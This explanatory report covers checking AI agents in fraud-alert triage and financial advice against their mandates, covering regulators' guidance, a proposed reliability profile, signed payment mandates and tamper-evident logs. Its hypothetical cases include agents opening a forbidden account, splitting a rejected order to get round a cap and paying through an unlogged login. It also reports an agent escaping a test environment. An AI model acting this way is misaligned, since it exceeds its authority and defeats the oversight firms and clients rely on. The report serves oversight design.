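# Checking that AI agents in fraud detection and financial advice act within their mandate

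## What these agents do and what has to be checked

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. It can look up a record, run a query, send a message or submit a payment, and it uses the result to choose its next step. Financial firms have long used older kinds of AI, often to produce a number, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. An agent can also act on such a number by closing a case, freezing an account or buying a fund, and a person may see the result only afterwards or never.

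An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Its mandate is what the principal has authorised, forbidden and required, together with the purpose behind those instructions. Firms have always had to check that clerks and advisers keep to their mandates, and much of what they have learned also applies to AI agents. But an agent can handle more cases in a day than a supervisor can read, and its mistakes may not resemble a clerk's. These difficulties arise both for an agent that works through a bank's fraud and money-laundering alerts and for one that advises a retail client on savings and investments.

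### An agent that triages alerts

Banks have to watch their customers' payments for signs of fraud and money laundering, which means disguising criminal proceeds as honest money. They use transaction monitoring software, which runs rules and statistical models over payments and flags suspicious patterns, such as cash deposits just under a reporting limit or money that enters an account and leaves within the hour. Most of these flags, called alerts, turn out to be harmless, because many honest people also move money quickly or deposit cash.

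Traditionally, a human investigator sorts them. If the investigator finds real grounds to suspect laundering or another crime, the bank files a suspicious-activity report, a confidential account sent to the country's financial-intelligence unit (in the United States, the Treasury's FinCEN). The core of the report is a narrative of who moved what money, when, through which accounts, and why the bank finds it suspicious. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer that it has filed a report.

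The triage agent takes over the investigator's first pass. It receives the alert with its score and the rule that triggered it, pulls the transaction history, and reads the customer's file for occupation, expected income and earlier alerts. It then checks whether the flagged payments fit the file, drafts a narrative, and recommends either closing the alert or escalating it, which means handing the decision to a person before anything takes effect. In a cautious deployment a person approves every recommendation. In a looser one the agent closes the low-risk alerts itself. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how firms might describe and test the limits of their agents, sets out five tiers of autonomy. Its example of the second-highest tier is a trade-surveillance agent, similar to the looser deployment, that closes low-scoring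 alerts with a documented rationale and escalates anything that involves a restricted security or an unknown pattern. The paper places the risk at this tier in the handoff. A person can take over only the alerts that the agent passes on, so human review works only if the agent recognises the cases it should not decide.

### An agent that gives financial advice

The advice agent first asks the client about her age, income, debts and existing savings, when she will need the money, and how large a loss she could bear. It may also read statements from accounts she has linked. It then compares products and recommends one or more, with reasons. If she has authorized it to, it also places the order.

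Much can go wrong before the agent recommends anything. A client who says she is "saving for a house" may plan to buy in six months or in ten years, and the right product depends almost entirely on which she means. The usual standard for a recommendation is suitability, meaning how well it fit the client's needs, means, knowledge and tolerance for risk when the agent gave it. Later returns are a poor guide to whether the advice was good, because an investment can gain or lose money whether or not it suited the client.

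### Authority, intention and quality

A reviewer can ask three questions about any single action by either agent: whether the agent had the authority to take it, whether it served what the principal meant, and whether it was a good decision. The answers can differ even for a single alert, but they usually agree, which makes it easy to treat the questions as one.

Suppose a bank lets its agent close any alert that scores under 20 if it writes down its reasons. The agent may read the customer's history and file but may not open other customers' accounts. It receives an alert with a score of 18 about a 79-year-old woman who has sent four payments of $1,900 in one week to a payee she had never paid before.

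If the agent closes the alert and gives the low score as its reason, it has acted within its authority. But the bank delegated these alerts to clear harmless ones from the queue, and the score was only a rough proxy for harmlessness. An investigator would have looked more closely at repeated equal payments from an elderly customer to a stranger. The agent has not done what the bank wanted, even if closing the alert was correct because the payee is, for example, her roofer.

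Suppose the agent opens the payee's account, which is at the same bank, sees each payment move to a crypto exchange within minutes, and escalates the alert. The escalation is right, and the bank is probably glad of it, but the agent broke an explicit prohibition by opening that account. The bank may have written that rule to protect its customers' privacy. Suppose instead that the agent stays inside the customer's file, finds a roofer's invoice, checks the amounts against it and closes the alert. It had the authority to do this kind of work, which is what the bank had in mind, but the invoice is forged and the money is gone.

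The three questions need different evidence. A reviewer can check whether the agent had authority by comparing what it did with what the rules allow, if both are written down. It is harder to check whether the agent did what its principal intended, because somebody has to say what a rule was for, and the principal may not have worked that out until a case like this one comes up. Whether the decision was good depends on facts outside the bank's systems, and for many closed alerts nobody ever learns them. The reviewer also has to choose between judging the decision on the evidence available at the time and judging it by the outcome. The agent that trusted the forged invoice may have done well given the evidence it had.

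Regulators tend to address authority and intention together. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, warns that agents "may act beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". An agent can stay within its actual permissions and still exceed the intended ones. The agent that closed the alert on its score alone did this.

### Whose intention counts

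FINRA's phrase also leaves open who "the user" is. In alert triage, it is fairly clearly the bank, which is the agent's principal because it runs the agent and sets its limits. The account holder has claims on the bank, including that it should not cut her off from her money without cause, but she does not instruct the agent and may never know that it has looked at her account. The regulator does not instruct the agent either. Law and supervision bind the bank and so limit what it can authorise the agent to do. For example, the bank cannot permit the agent to ignore a well-founded suspicion, because the bank is not allowed to ignore one itself.

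In financial advice, the firm configures the agent, but the agent acts for the client, and US brokers and investment advisers must make recommendations in the client's best interest. A workable reading is that the client's intention determines the purpose of a recommendation, and the firm's instructions limit how the agent can pursue it, including which products it can consider, how large an order it can place and when a person has to approve. The two can conflict if the firm steers its agent towards funds on which the firm earns more. An agent that follows those instructions perfectly may be failing the client with every recommendation. As the law firm Debevoise notes in *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), firms remain responsible for recommendations and decisions that generative AI has influenced.

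Errors by these agents can do serious harm because many are hard to correct. Instant payments settle in seconds and fraudsters move the money on at once, so reopening a wrongly closed fraud alert a week later seldom recovers it. A missed laundering case leaves a criminal group with a working bank account. Freezing an innocent customer's account can make rent and wage payments fail, and confidentiality rules may keep the bank from explaining the freeze. A 60-year-old client whose savings went into the wrong fund has few working years left to make up the loss.

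Agents can also repeat an error across a whole firm, whereas a careless investigator mishandles only her own files. Many banks now let their staff build agents on a shared internal platform. Hsu and colleagues point out that a fault in the platform, such as a template that grants too much access, would then appear in all of those agents at once.

### How far adoption has gone

In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, 52% of financial-sector respondents reported active adoption of agentic AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). That total includes 29% who were only running pilots. The other 23% had moved past trials and were scaling agents up or transforming their work with them.

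Higher published figures cover more than agents. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) cites research by the outlet's own data arm in which 95% of large financial firms had widely deployed or embedded "newer AI tools" in their data and technology processes. A tool that summarises documents would count towards that figure. Summarising and extracting information was the most common use of generative AI that FINRA found among its member firms in late 2025, and in January 2026 it described firms as beginning to experiment with agents, according to Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026).

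Individual firms report large internal programmes. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, where 20,000 employees are building agents on an in-house platform; DBS, whose agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 staff; and the payments company Stripe, which each week merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes after human review. In the DBS and Stripe examples, a person takes over once the agent has produced a draft. None of these figures covers what would matter most here, which is how many fraud alerts an agent closes alone or how many client orders it places.

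### What supervisors have said so far

FINRA published its list of agent risks on 9 December 2025, in the first of its annual oversight reports to discuss agents. Besides agents that exceed their authority, the list includes agents that act without human approval, chains of reasoning too long to trace or explain, the mishandling of sensitive data, and general-purpose agents that lack knowledge of the industry. It also includes badly designed reward functions, the scores that developers train a system to maximise, because these could push an agent towards decisions that hurt investors. The familiar faults of generative AI, such as bias and invented facts, also remain. According to Debevoise's summary, FINRA suggests that firms monitor what an agent can access, track its actions and decisions, decide where a person must be involved, and build in constraints on its behaviour. FINRA wrote no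 new rules for these risks. Taft's *AI In The Crosshairs* (2026) quotes its position that existing rules apply to generative AI "just as they apply when firms use any other technology or tool".

The US federal banking agencies, by contrast, left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2, the guidance on model risk management they issued in April 2026. Under model risk management, a bank keeps an inventory of its quantitative models, has independent staff validate them, and monitors their errors. The exclusion has an odd result for alert triage, because the guidance can cover the statistical model that raises an alert but not the agent that reads the alert and closes it.

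Hsu and colleagues think the exclusion made an existing problem worse. Supervisors already lacked a common vocabulary for discussing agents with banks and had little means of comparing deployments across banks. If an agent causes serious harm at a regulated firm before such a vocabulary exists, they expect a blunt regulatory response that will also hurt useful deployments. Their view carries some weight because Mike Hsu used to run the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, but they are also proposing their own framework to fill the gap.

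There are reasonable arguments for leaving AI agents out of guidance written for conventional models, but they support writing separate guidance for agents and are a much weaker reason for having nothing specific in the meantime. Validators test a conventional model by comparing its estimates with what later happened. An agent also takes actions, and its risk changes whenever somebody updates the underlying model, adds a tool or widens its credentials. If a bank tested an agent with a procedure built for credit scores, the resulting certificate might mean little. The bank would also still have a general duty to control its operations, even if one piece of guidance left agents out.

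International guidance has moved faster. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft sets out 12 non-binding practices. Four concern governance of the whole organisation, from the board's role to staff skills. Six cover the stages of a particular use of AI: assessing its risk, selecting a system, governing data, explaining outputs, testing and monitoring performance, and arranging human oversight. The last two deal with cyber risk and outside suppliers. For agents, the draft proposes limits on what they can do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set amount. It also suggests, as Khaleej Times reported, that firms might adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as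 "synthetic employees".

The final version appeared on 15 October 2026 without that suggestion. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is substantive because personnel controls work partly by relying on employees to fill gaps in their instructions with common sense about what their employer wants. With the 79-year-old's payments, the bank was relying on that common sense and had not written it down.

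In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. CNA lists this among a series of incidents that have made policymakers more worried about AI systems getting around their safeguards.

By October, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation were asking US banks how they control AI agents, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters account carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The agencies asked what limits banks place on agents, how banks monitor and approve agents' actions, and whether a bank can track and audit what an agent decided. They also asked what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how the bank would shut down an autonomous system. The inquiries centred on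 uses such as cybersecurity, and the sources said the agencies were gathering information and had not yet prescribed any measures. All three agencies declined to comment.

Nearly all of those questions are about authority and control. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment advisers, comes closer to addressing quality in the examination priorities it released on 23 October. Its examiners will review how firms supervise their own use of AI in fraud detection. National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) reports that they will also assess whether algorithms produce advice consistent with investors' profiles or stated strategies. For that, an examiner needs to compare the recommendation with the client's circumstances, because a list of the agent's permissions doesn't show whether the advice fits the client.

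## The mandate: what the agent is allowed and obliged to do

An agent's mandate can have seven parts. Permissions are the actions it may take. In the case of the 79-year-old's payments, the triage agent was allowed to read her history and file and to close any alert that scored under 20. Prohibitions are actions it may not take even when they would help, such as opening another customer's account. Duties are actions it must take, such as recording its reasons for closing an alert or escalating a case it cannot explain. A mandate needs duties because an agent could obey every prohibition by doing nothing, which would leave the bank's alerts unread.

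Quantitative limits put numbers on a permission, such as the score of 20 or a maximum order size for an advice agent. The purpose is the reason the principal gave the authority, which for the triage agent was to clear harmless alerts from the queue. The duration fixes when the authority starts and ends. Revocation covers who can withdraw it early, how the withdrawal reaches the agent's systems, and what happens to unfinished work, such as an order the agent has sent but the market has not yet filled.

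The purpose matters most where the other parts leave the agent a choice. A sensible default is to let the purpose narrow a permission but not widen one. In the woman's case, the agent should therefore have looked beyond the score, but not into the payee's account. If the agent can decide when the purpose outweighs a prohibition, the bank can't rely on any of its prohibitions. A bank might still prefer an agent that breaks a minor rule to one that lets a theft go ahead, but in this case the agent could have escalated the alert without opening the account.

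### Access, instructions and interests

Technical access is what the agent's credentials let it do, and it can be wider than the mandate. The triage agent could open the payee's account because its login worked there, even though the bank had forbidden it to. Hsu and colleagues note that even the teams that deploy agents do not always measure how much those agents can access. Access can also be too narrow. If the mandate requires the agent to escalate doubtful cases but the agent has no tool for reaching an analyst, it cannot do so, however good its judgment is.

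The instruction in the prompt is evidence of the agent's mandate, but the law, the bank's policies and the client's contract usually help define it too. Suppose an agent may close only alerts that score under 20. If a supervisor types "clear the queue by Friday", that limit still applies unless the supervisor has the power to raise it. Some of the text an agent reads carries no authority, such as a payment reference that reads "checked, please close", because it comes from whoever sent the payment.

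The principal's interest is what would be good for her, whether or not she has authorised it. Suppose a client has inherited shares in a single company and tells her advice agent never to sell them. The agent can tell her that selling some would probably reduce her risk, but it would exceed its mandate by selling any. The agent should follow her interest where the mandate leaves a choice open, for example by recommending the cheaper of two permitted funds that hold the same investments.

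### The Agent Reliability Profile

The Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues propose, is a standard form for stating what an agent may do and claiming that it stays within those bounds. For a deployment D, which includes the model, its tools, credentials and settings, and the person accountable for it, they write the scope of the claim as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

Here T is the autonomy tier, O is the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and C is the control envelope. The firm claims only that the agent works reliably inside this scope.

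At tier T0, the agent can only read or suggest, and a person does the work. At T1, it helps with single actions, each of which a person starts. At T2, it carries out a task of several steps, but a person approves every action of consequence. At T3, it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or a defined warning sign appears. At T4, nobody approves its actions at the time. Software blocks any action outside the agent's limits, and the system must bring itself to a safe state when something fails, because no person is standing by. Card-fraud software that approves or declines a payment within milliseconds is an example of T4. Status U, for "unprofiled", applies when a firm has not specified the agent's limits or its fallback. The firm must then fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

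Each deployment has its own tier, so the same product can be T2 at one bank and T3 at another. The tier also depends on how people use the agent, so a deployment counts as T3 if analysts approve whatever the agent proposes without reading it, even if the settings require approval.

The operational design domain is the context in which the firm intends the agent to work: the task, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues borrowed the idea from automated driving, where a car may be safe on a dry motorway but unsafe in other conditions. The agent should detect when a case lies outside its domain and then stop, refuse or escalate. The control envelope is the set of safeguards around the agent, such as approval steps, spending caps, restricted credentials and logs.

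The Profile sorts actions into twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard they are to reverse and how much damage they can do.

| Class | Examples | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions, read case files | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Score, simulate, reconcile | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Narratives, emails, draft filings | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest an outcome, escalate | Fully reversible |
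| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire, execute a payment | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Suspicious-activity reports, returns | Irreversible, with legal effect |
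| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | Irreversible, and adds to other risks |
| A12 Delegate | Create sub-agents, pass on credentials | Multiplies what the agent can do |

Separating the action classes from the autonomy tier is useful because the tier alone doesn't determine how much damage an agent can do. An agent that reads files with no supervision can do less damage through its actions than one that prepares a wire transfer for a busy employee to approve with one click, even though the second has a lower tier. The Profile also records how sensitive the agent's data are, because a read-only agent can still expose sensitive data.

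However, the last column describes how easily a firm can undo the action itself, and the consequences can be harder to undo. A bank can reopen a fraud case, for example, but the money may already be gone. A recommendation counts as fully reversible, which is reasonable when an analyst reads it before deciding, but less reasonable when a client acts on bad advice and sells her pension investments after a market fall.

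The firm must state the claim so that a test can refute it. The action claim fails if the agent's credentials permit any class of action outside A⁺, the domain claim fails if the agent keeps acting after leaving its domain, and the control claim fails if a safeguard exists in the documents but not in the running system. The issued Profile adds the evidence, a set of minimum conditions called floors, and a validity period. A failed floor blocks the Profile however well the agent performs on average. The form stays the same whether the firm only asserts the claim, tests it, or has an outsider test it.

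Some changes normally void the claim before the period ends. They include a new domain, a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical control, new access, new ways for agents to delegate to one another, and a change to the model or surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour. If the firm built the agent on a shared platform, a material change to the platform voids the claims for every agent that relies on it. Hsu and colleagues also mention a stricter option, in which a Profile would lapse after a fixed number of days unless the firm renewed it on fresh evidence.

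A void Profile does not by itself end the agent's mandate. When a supplier updates the model, the bank's grant of authority may be unchanged, but the bank has lost its evidence that the agent stays within it. Somebody still has to decide whether the agent keeps working during the retest.

### Profiles for alert triage and advice

Hsu and colleagues fill in the form for an alert-triage agent but not for an advice agent, although personal financial guidance is among the 52 possible uses they list. The right-hand column below is an invented example in the same form.

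| Part | Alert-triage agent (published example) | Advice agent (invented illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T2. Works an alert from start to finish and recommends an outcome with its reasoning. An analyst approves before any case is resolved. | T2. Questions the client, compares products and recommends one. The client approves every order. |
| Domain | Retail alerts for structuring (splitting sums to stay under a reporting limit) and rapid movement of funds. Uses the case system, transaction histories, customer profiles, screening data, guidance on laundering patterns and the bank's filing standard. | US retail clients with savings or retirement goals. Uses the client's answers, linked accounts, and documents for insured deposits and 30 listed funds. |
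| Permitted actions | A1 to A4: read case data, query transactions, retrieve policy and guidance, draft a narrative, recommend an outcome. | A1 to A4, and A8 only to place an approved order that the client can still cancel. |
| Prohibited actions | Close or resolve a case, file with a regulator, block an account, get in touch with the customer or any third party, pass customer data on beyond the case. | Withdraw money, borrow, trade without approval, recommend unlisted products, change its own permissions, delegate to another agent. |
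| Controls | Analyst approval before any outcome, read-only access to customer data, a record that preserves the evidence. | An approval screen showing product, amount and charges; a credential that cannot withdraw money; a cap of $10,000 per order; a full record. |
| Floors | No attempt at a prohibited outcome, filing or customer contact. No invented facts in a narrative. Recognition of out-of-domain cases above a set threshold. Verified handling of customer data. | No attempt to order without approval. No invented facts about a product. No recommendation before the client has said when she needs the money and what loss she can bear. |
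| Outside the claim | Trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, complex shell structures, other jurisdictions, any looser controls. | Derivatives, pension transfers, insurance, tax planning, clients outside the US, any looser controls. |
| Validity | One month, or until a material change to the model, tools, laundering patterns covered or controls. | One month, or until a material change to the model, tools, product list or controls. |

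The published example describes the cautious version of alert triage. A bank that lets its agent close alerts scoring under 20 would have to claim T3 and add A6 to the permitted classes, and evidence about the cautious version would not apply to this version. Moving funds and delegating, among other classes, appear in neither of the example's lists. Omitting a class amounts to forbidding it, because the claim fails if the agent's credentials allow anything outside A⁺. Explicitly prohibiting an action is stricter in this example, because the floors count even an attempt at a prohibited filing as a failure.

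The action classes are coarser than a real mandate. Opening the payee's account and opening the customer's own file are both A1, so a list of classes cannot forbid the first and permit the second. The bank would have to record the difference in the domain or build it into the credentials. The advice agent's Profile also covers a whole deployment, which may serve thousands of clients, each with her own mandate. One client may have ruled out tobacco companies, and another may have capped her orders at $500. The Profile can set only the outer limits within which every client's mandate must fit.

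S(D) also omits purpose. The domain specifies that the agent handles retail alerts, but not why the bank wanted them handled. Hsu and colleagues define reliability as assurance that the agent stays within "intended bounds", but an assessor can test only the stated bounds. An agent that closed every low-scoring alert unread could satisfy every element of a T3 scope, unless the firm had added a floor requiring it to investigate.

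### Signed mandates for payments

The advice agent in the table needs the client's approval for each order, and the broker may want proof of that approval. Online shops may want the same proof when an agent pays with a customer's card. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to supply it. AP2 uses "mandate" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean a digitally signed document that authorises a purchase or payment. A digital signature is a code that software computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the document and that nobody has altered it since.

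The first version of the protocol had three such documents. One, the intent mandate, covered purchases made while the user was absent. The shopping agent wrote it from her request, and she signed it, typically with a key stored in her device's hardware. It could specify the parties, the payment methods the agent could charge, the products or kinds of product she wanted, and conditions such as a right to a refund. It could also include an expiry time and the agent's restatement of her request in plain language.

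The cart mandate covered purchases made with the user present. The merchant drew up the cart and signed it as a promise to fulfil the order. The user then signed to approve the exact goods, price, delivery address and payment method. The payment mandate showed the card network and the bank that issued the card that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. According to *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security study of the protocol, all three steps required the user's approval and a cryptographic signature.

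Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and was still the documented version in August. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces the three documents with two, a checkout mandate for what the user buys and a payment mandate for how she pays. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, much as the intent mandate did, and a closed one approves a specific purchase, like the cart mandate. A user who is present approves the closed mandates herself. Otherwise, she approves open mandates containing the agent's public key in advance. The agent later signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them together with the open ones.

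AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an agent buying gold sneakers. The open mandates allow the agent to buy one pair of a named model from one merchant for at most $200, and they expire after an hour. The agent finds the shoes for $199 and signs closed mandates for that purchase.

The merchant checks the signatures, confirms that the closed checkout mandate refers to the cart it drew up itself, and tests the cart against each condition. The credential provider, which is the wallet or bank that supplies the user's payment details, checks the payment mandate before it releases anything the merchant can charge. It can check the payee, the amount, the card, the date and, if the user set a budget, a running total. It does not need to see what is in the cart. The payment mandate identifies the cart only by a hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed cart,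 which lets an investigator match the payment to the goods in a dispute. Deterministic code must perform all of these checks, and a condition that the verifier does not recognise counts as failed.

These documents cover permissions, limits and duration well but are weaker on revocation. The documentation recommends short expiry times and says that the shopping agent should give users a way to manage active mandates, but it defines no message for telling a merchant that the user has changed her mind. The new documents also cover purpose less well than the first version did. If the user will be absent at the time of purchase, the agent still has to repeat its understanding of the task to her for approval, but no standard field preserves what it told her.

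Mastercard has a comparable scheme called Verifiable Intent. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards, Mastercard developed it with Google to work with the Agent Payments Protocol and to let users authorise and control what agents do for them. Both companies have contributed their schemes to the association. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that one of the association's working groups will draw on them to write specifications for purchases by agents, while another studies how users can delegate actions securely. The existing Agent Payments Protocol is built around shopping carts, but others can define new kinds of mandate and condition for it, so a broker could adapt it to orders for funds.

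### What a valid signature shows

The specification for AP2 states that the conditions in an open mandate let a verifier confirm that a purchase matches the user's intent. This claim goes further than the checks can support. Applied to an advice agent whose client has signed an open mandate, the argument behind it has five premises:

1. The signature is valid, so the client approved this text and nobody has changed it.
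2. The client understood the text in the same way as the software that checks it.
3. The agent's action meets every condition in the text.
4. The client left no condition out, so she would accept any action that meets the ones she signed.
5. If she would accept each action separately, she would accept their combined result.

Therefore the agent acted as she intended.

Software can check the third premise if the verifier has the information each condition requires, and it can check most of the first premise. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) says a signed mandate guarantees that the text is unaltered, comes from the right key and has not expired. That key may belong to someone other than the user, since AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign after obtaining the user's consent. The signature then shows that the company vouches for the user's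 consent, which is useful evidence but weaker than a signature from the user's own device.

The other premises concern the gap between what the text of a mandate permits and what the client meant to permit. A verifier can establish that the text permits an action. To conclude that the client also meant to permit it, the verifier has to assume that the text permits nothing beyond what the client intended, and no signature can prove that.

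The second premise fails when an instruction is vague. Suppose a client who plans to buy a house next year tells the agent to "keep my savings safe". The agent turns this into an open mandate to buy US government bond funds and shows it to her. She signs because she thinks of government bonds as safe. The agent then buys a fund of 30-year bonds, which meets every condition but can lose a fifth of its value if interest rates rise sharply. By "safe" she meant that the money had to be there next year, which points to an insured deposit. The mandate she signed rests on a misunderstanding that arose when the agent worked out what she wanted, and the specification leaves that step out of scope.

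The case is harder if the client has never thought about whether she fears a fall in value, inflation or the failure of her bank. She then has no settled intention for the agent to follow, and no later check of the record will find one, so the agent has to ask her before it drafts the mandate.

The fourth premise fails even when every word is clear. Another client allows her agent to invest up to $500 a month in any of 30 listed funds. In March, the agent puts $500 into an energy fund. She works for an oil company, so she could now lose both her job and her savings if the oil price fell. She never excluded energy funds because nobody asked where she worked. The purchase is in L, but it is outside M because she would have refused it.

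She can be responsible for a purchase without having intended it. Her approval of the list may be a fair reason for her to bear the loss, and the protocol's designers do want signed mandates to serve as evidence about accountability. In the security section of the documentation, they make the more careful claim that the conditions limit the worst financial result even when the agent chooses badly. This is true of the energy fund, which could cost her at most $500 that month. In red-team studies, researchers who attack a system to find its weaknesses have influenced agents' choices within valid mandates.

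Tighter conditions shrink L and so remove some of these cases. But if the client names a single fund, a price and a date, she has made nearly all the decisions herself, and the agent saves her little work by carrying them out. In the strictest case, she approves each purchase on screen. Even then, her approval shows what she saw and accepted but does not establish that she understood the product or that it suited her.

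The fifth premise fails when permitted steps add up to a forbidden result. Suppose a client with $30,000 in savings tells her agent never to put more than 20% of it into one company. The agent buys three listed technology funds for $10,000 each, and each fund holds a quarter of its assets in the same chipmaker. Each purchase adds $2,500 of exposure to that company, or about 8% of her savings, so it passes if the verifier checks it alone. Together, the three purchases bring her exposure to $7,500, or 25% of her savings, which exceeds her limit.

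AP2 can add up payments under a single open mandate, and a budget condition would stop the agent from spending more than $30,000, but AP2 has no standard condition for what the purchases contain. Its privacy rules also let each seller see only the client's conditions that its own sale requires, so none of the three sellers would know about the other two funds. Several agents can create the same problem even when no money limit is involved. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, which together amount to an action that no single agent could perform. The researchers would therefore test the whole system and record the combined action in its Profile. In the case of the three funds, probably only the firm that runs the agent could notice the breach, and only if it keeps all three orders together with the client's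 20% limit and checks what the funds hold.

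## The record: logs and the agent's own account of its actions

Whether the firm could notice the breach in the three-fund example depends on its record, the stored evidence of what the agent read, called, changed and reported. A record is sufficient for verification if a reviewer who was not there can use it to decide whether the agent complied with each rule in the mandate, without relying on the agent's own account.

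For the 79-year-old's payments, such a record might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and deployment version | Triage agent, with the versions of its model, instructions and tools | Whether the bank had tested this deployment |
| Mandate in force | Policy 12: close alerts under 20, open no other customer's account | Which rules applied at that moment |
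| Inputs read | The alert with its score of 18, her file, her payments, the roofer's invoice | What evidence the agent had |
| Tool call with parameters | "Open file", with her customer number | Whose file the agent opened |
| Result | The file's contents, or an error | What the agent learned from the call |
| Approval | None needed, or the analyst's name and the screen she saw | Who else is answerable |
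| State change | Alert moved from open to closed | What the agent altered |
| Time | Taken from a clock that the agent cannot set | What happened first |

Omitting a single field from a log can make a rule impossible to check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking a rule against a record has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record cannot settle the matter. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the outcome is always the third, however many events the firm has logged. Suppose the bank's log shows that the agent "opened a customer file" but omits the customer number. The bank then cannot establish from the log whether the agent opened the payee's account.

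### Four properties of a record

A complete record contains every relevant event, including failed attempts. Suppose an advice agent with a cap of $10,000 per order tries to place one for $15,000. The broker's software rejects it, and the agent then sends two orders, for $10,000 and $5,000. If the log leaves out the rejection, a reviewer sees only two ordinary purchases and can't tell that the agent worked around its cap. Nian and colleagues consider retries, approvals and handoffs between agents to be among the most neglected parts of existing logs.

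Integrity means that nobody has altered the record since the software wrote it. Nian and colleagues grade it on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, users can add entries but not change or delete them. Level 2 links the entries with hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures, so an outsider can verify the record without trusting the firm that kept it.

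Attribution connects each action to whoever caused it. The immediate caller is usually easy to log, but an order may have passed from a client to her agent, then to a second agent, then to a trading tool. If several agents share one login, their actions appear in the payment system as a single user's. In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list traceable identity and auditability as two separate principles out of ten for managing the risks of agents.

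A reviewer can reconstruct a decision if the record holds enough to replay it. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) lists what this requires as the model version, the policy, the tool definitions, any random seeds, and a stored copy of every outside input. Its example is an agent that looks up how a share has performed over two weeks. If the firm has not kept the website's reply, it cannot replay the task, because the live site now returns different prices. Replay also requires software that always produces the same output from the same inputs. A bank that rents its model from a supplier may not be able to meet that condition once the supplier has retired the version it used. The reviewer could still judge whether the stored inputs supported the decision, but could not confirm that they would produce it again.

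### A hash chain on three payments

Hashes, which AP2 uses to tie a payment to a cart, can also link the entries of a log into a chain. This works because, with a good hash function, nobody knows how to find two documents that share a hash. If record(i) is the i-th entry and H is the hash function, the logging software computes

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

so each hash depends on its own entry and on all the entries before it.

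Real hashes are long (SHA-256, a common function, produces 64 characters), but a three-digit toy version works the same way. Each payment's hash is the last three digits of the sum of the payment amount, the receiving account number, and seven times the previous hash. The chain starts from h(0) = 0, and a client's agent makes three payments.

| i | Payment | Calculation | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
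| 1 | $400 to account 12 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2 | $250 to account 47 | 7 × 412 + 297 = 3,181 | 181 |
| 3 | $900 to account 85 | 7 × 181 + 985 = 2,252 | 252 |

Suppose an employee later changes the second payment in the log to $200. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 7 × 412 + 247 = 3,131, so the second hash should be 131, but the log has 181. The third comes out as 902 where the log has 252. (The toy function is easy to cheat, since a payment of $247 to account 50 would also give 181. A real hash function is there to prevent exactly this.)

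An employee who can rewrite entries may also be able to rewrite the hashes, storing 131 and 902 in the log. The auditor will then find a consistent chain, unless she can compare it with the original final hash, 252, kept somewhere the employee cannot reach. Firms can sign that hash or deposit it with an outsider. The outside copy also lets the auditor detect the deletion of the last entry, which leaves a shorter but valid chain.

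Now suppose the agent also sent $600 to account 60, using a second login that the logging software does not cover. The log still has the same three entries, with hashes 412, 181 and 252, and every check passes. The chain protects only the entries the software recorded, whether they are true or false.

Rhodes and Kang are explicit about this. In their scheme, completeness is an assumption about how the firm has set up its systems, and cryptography can't supply it. They bound an attacker's chance of producing a record that passes every check while the agent has in fact broken a guarantee:

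chance ≤ negligible + ε(missing) + ε(inputs) + ε(clock)

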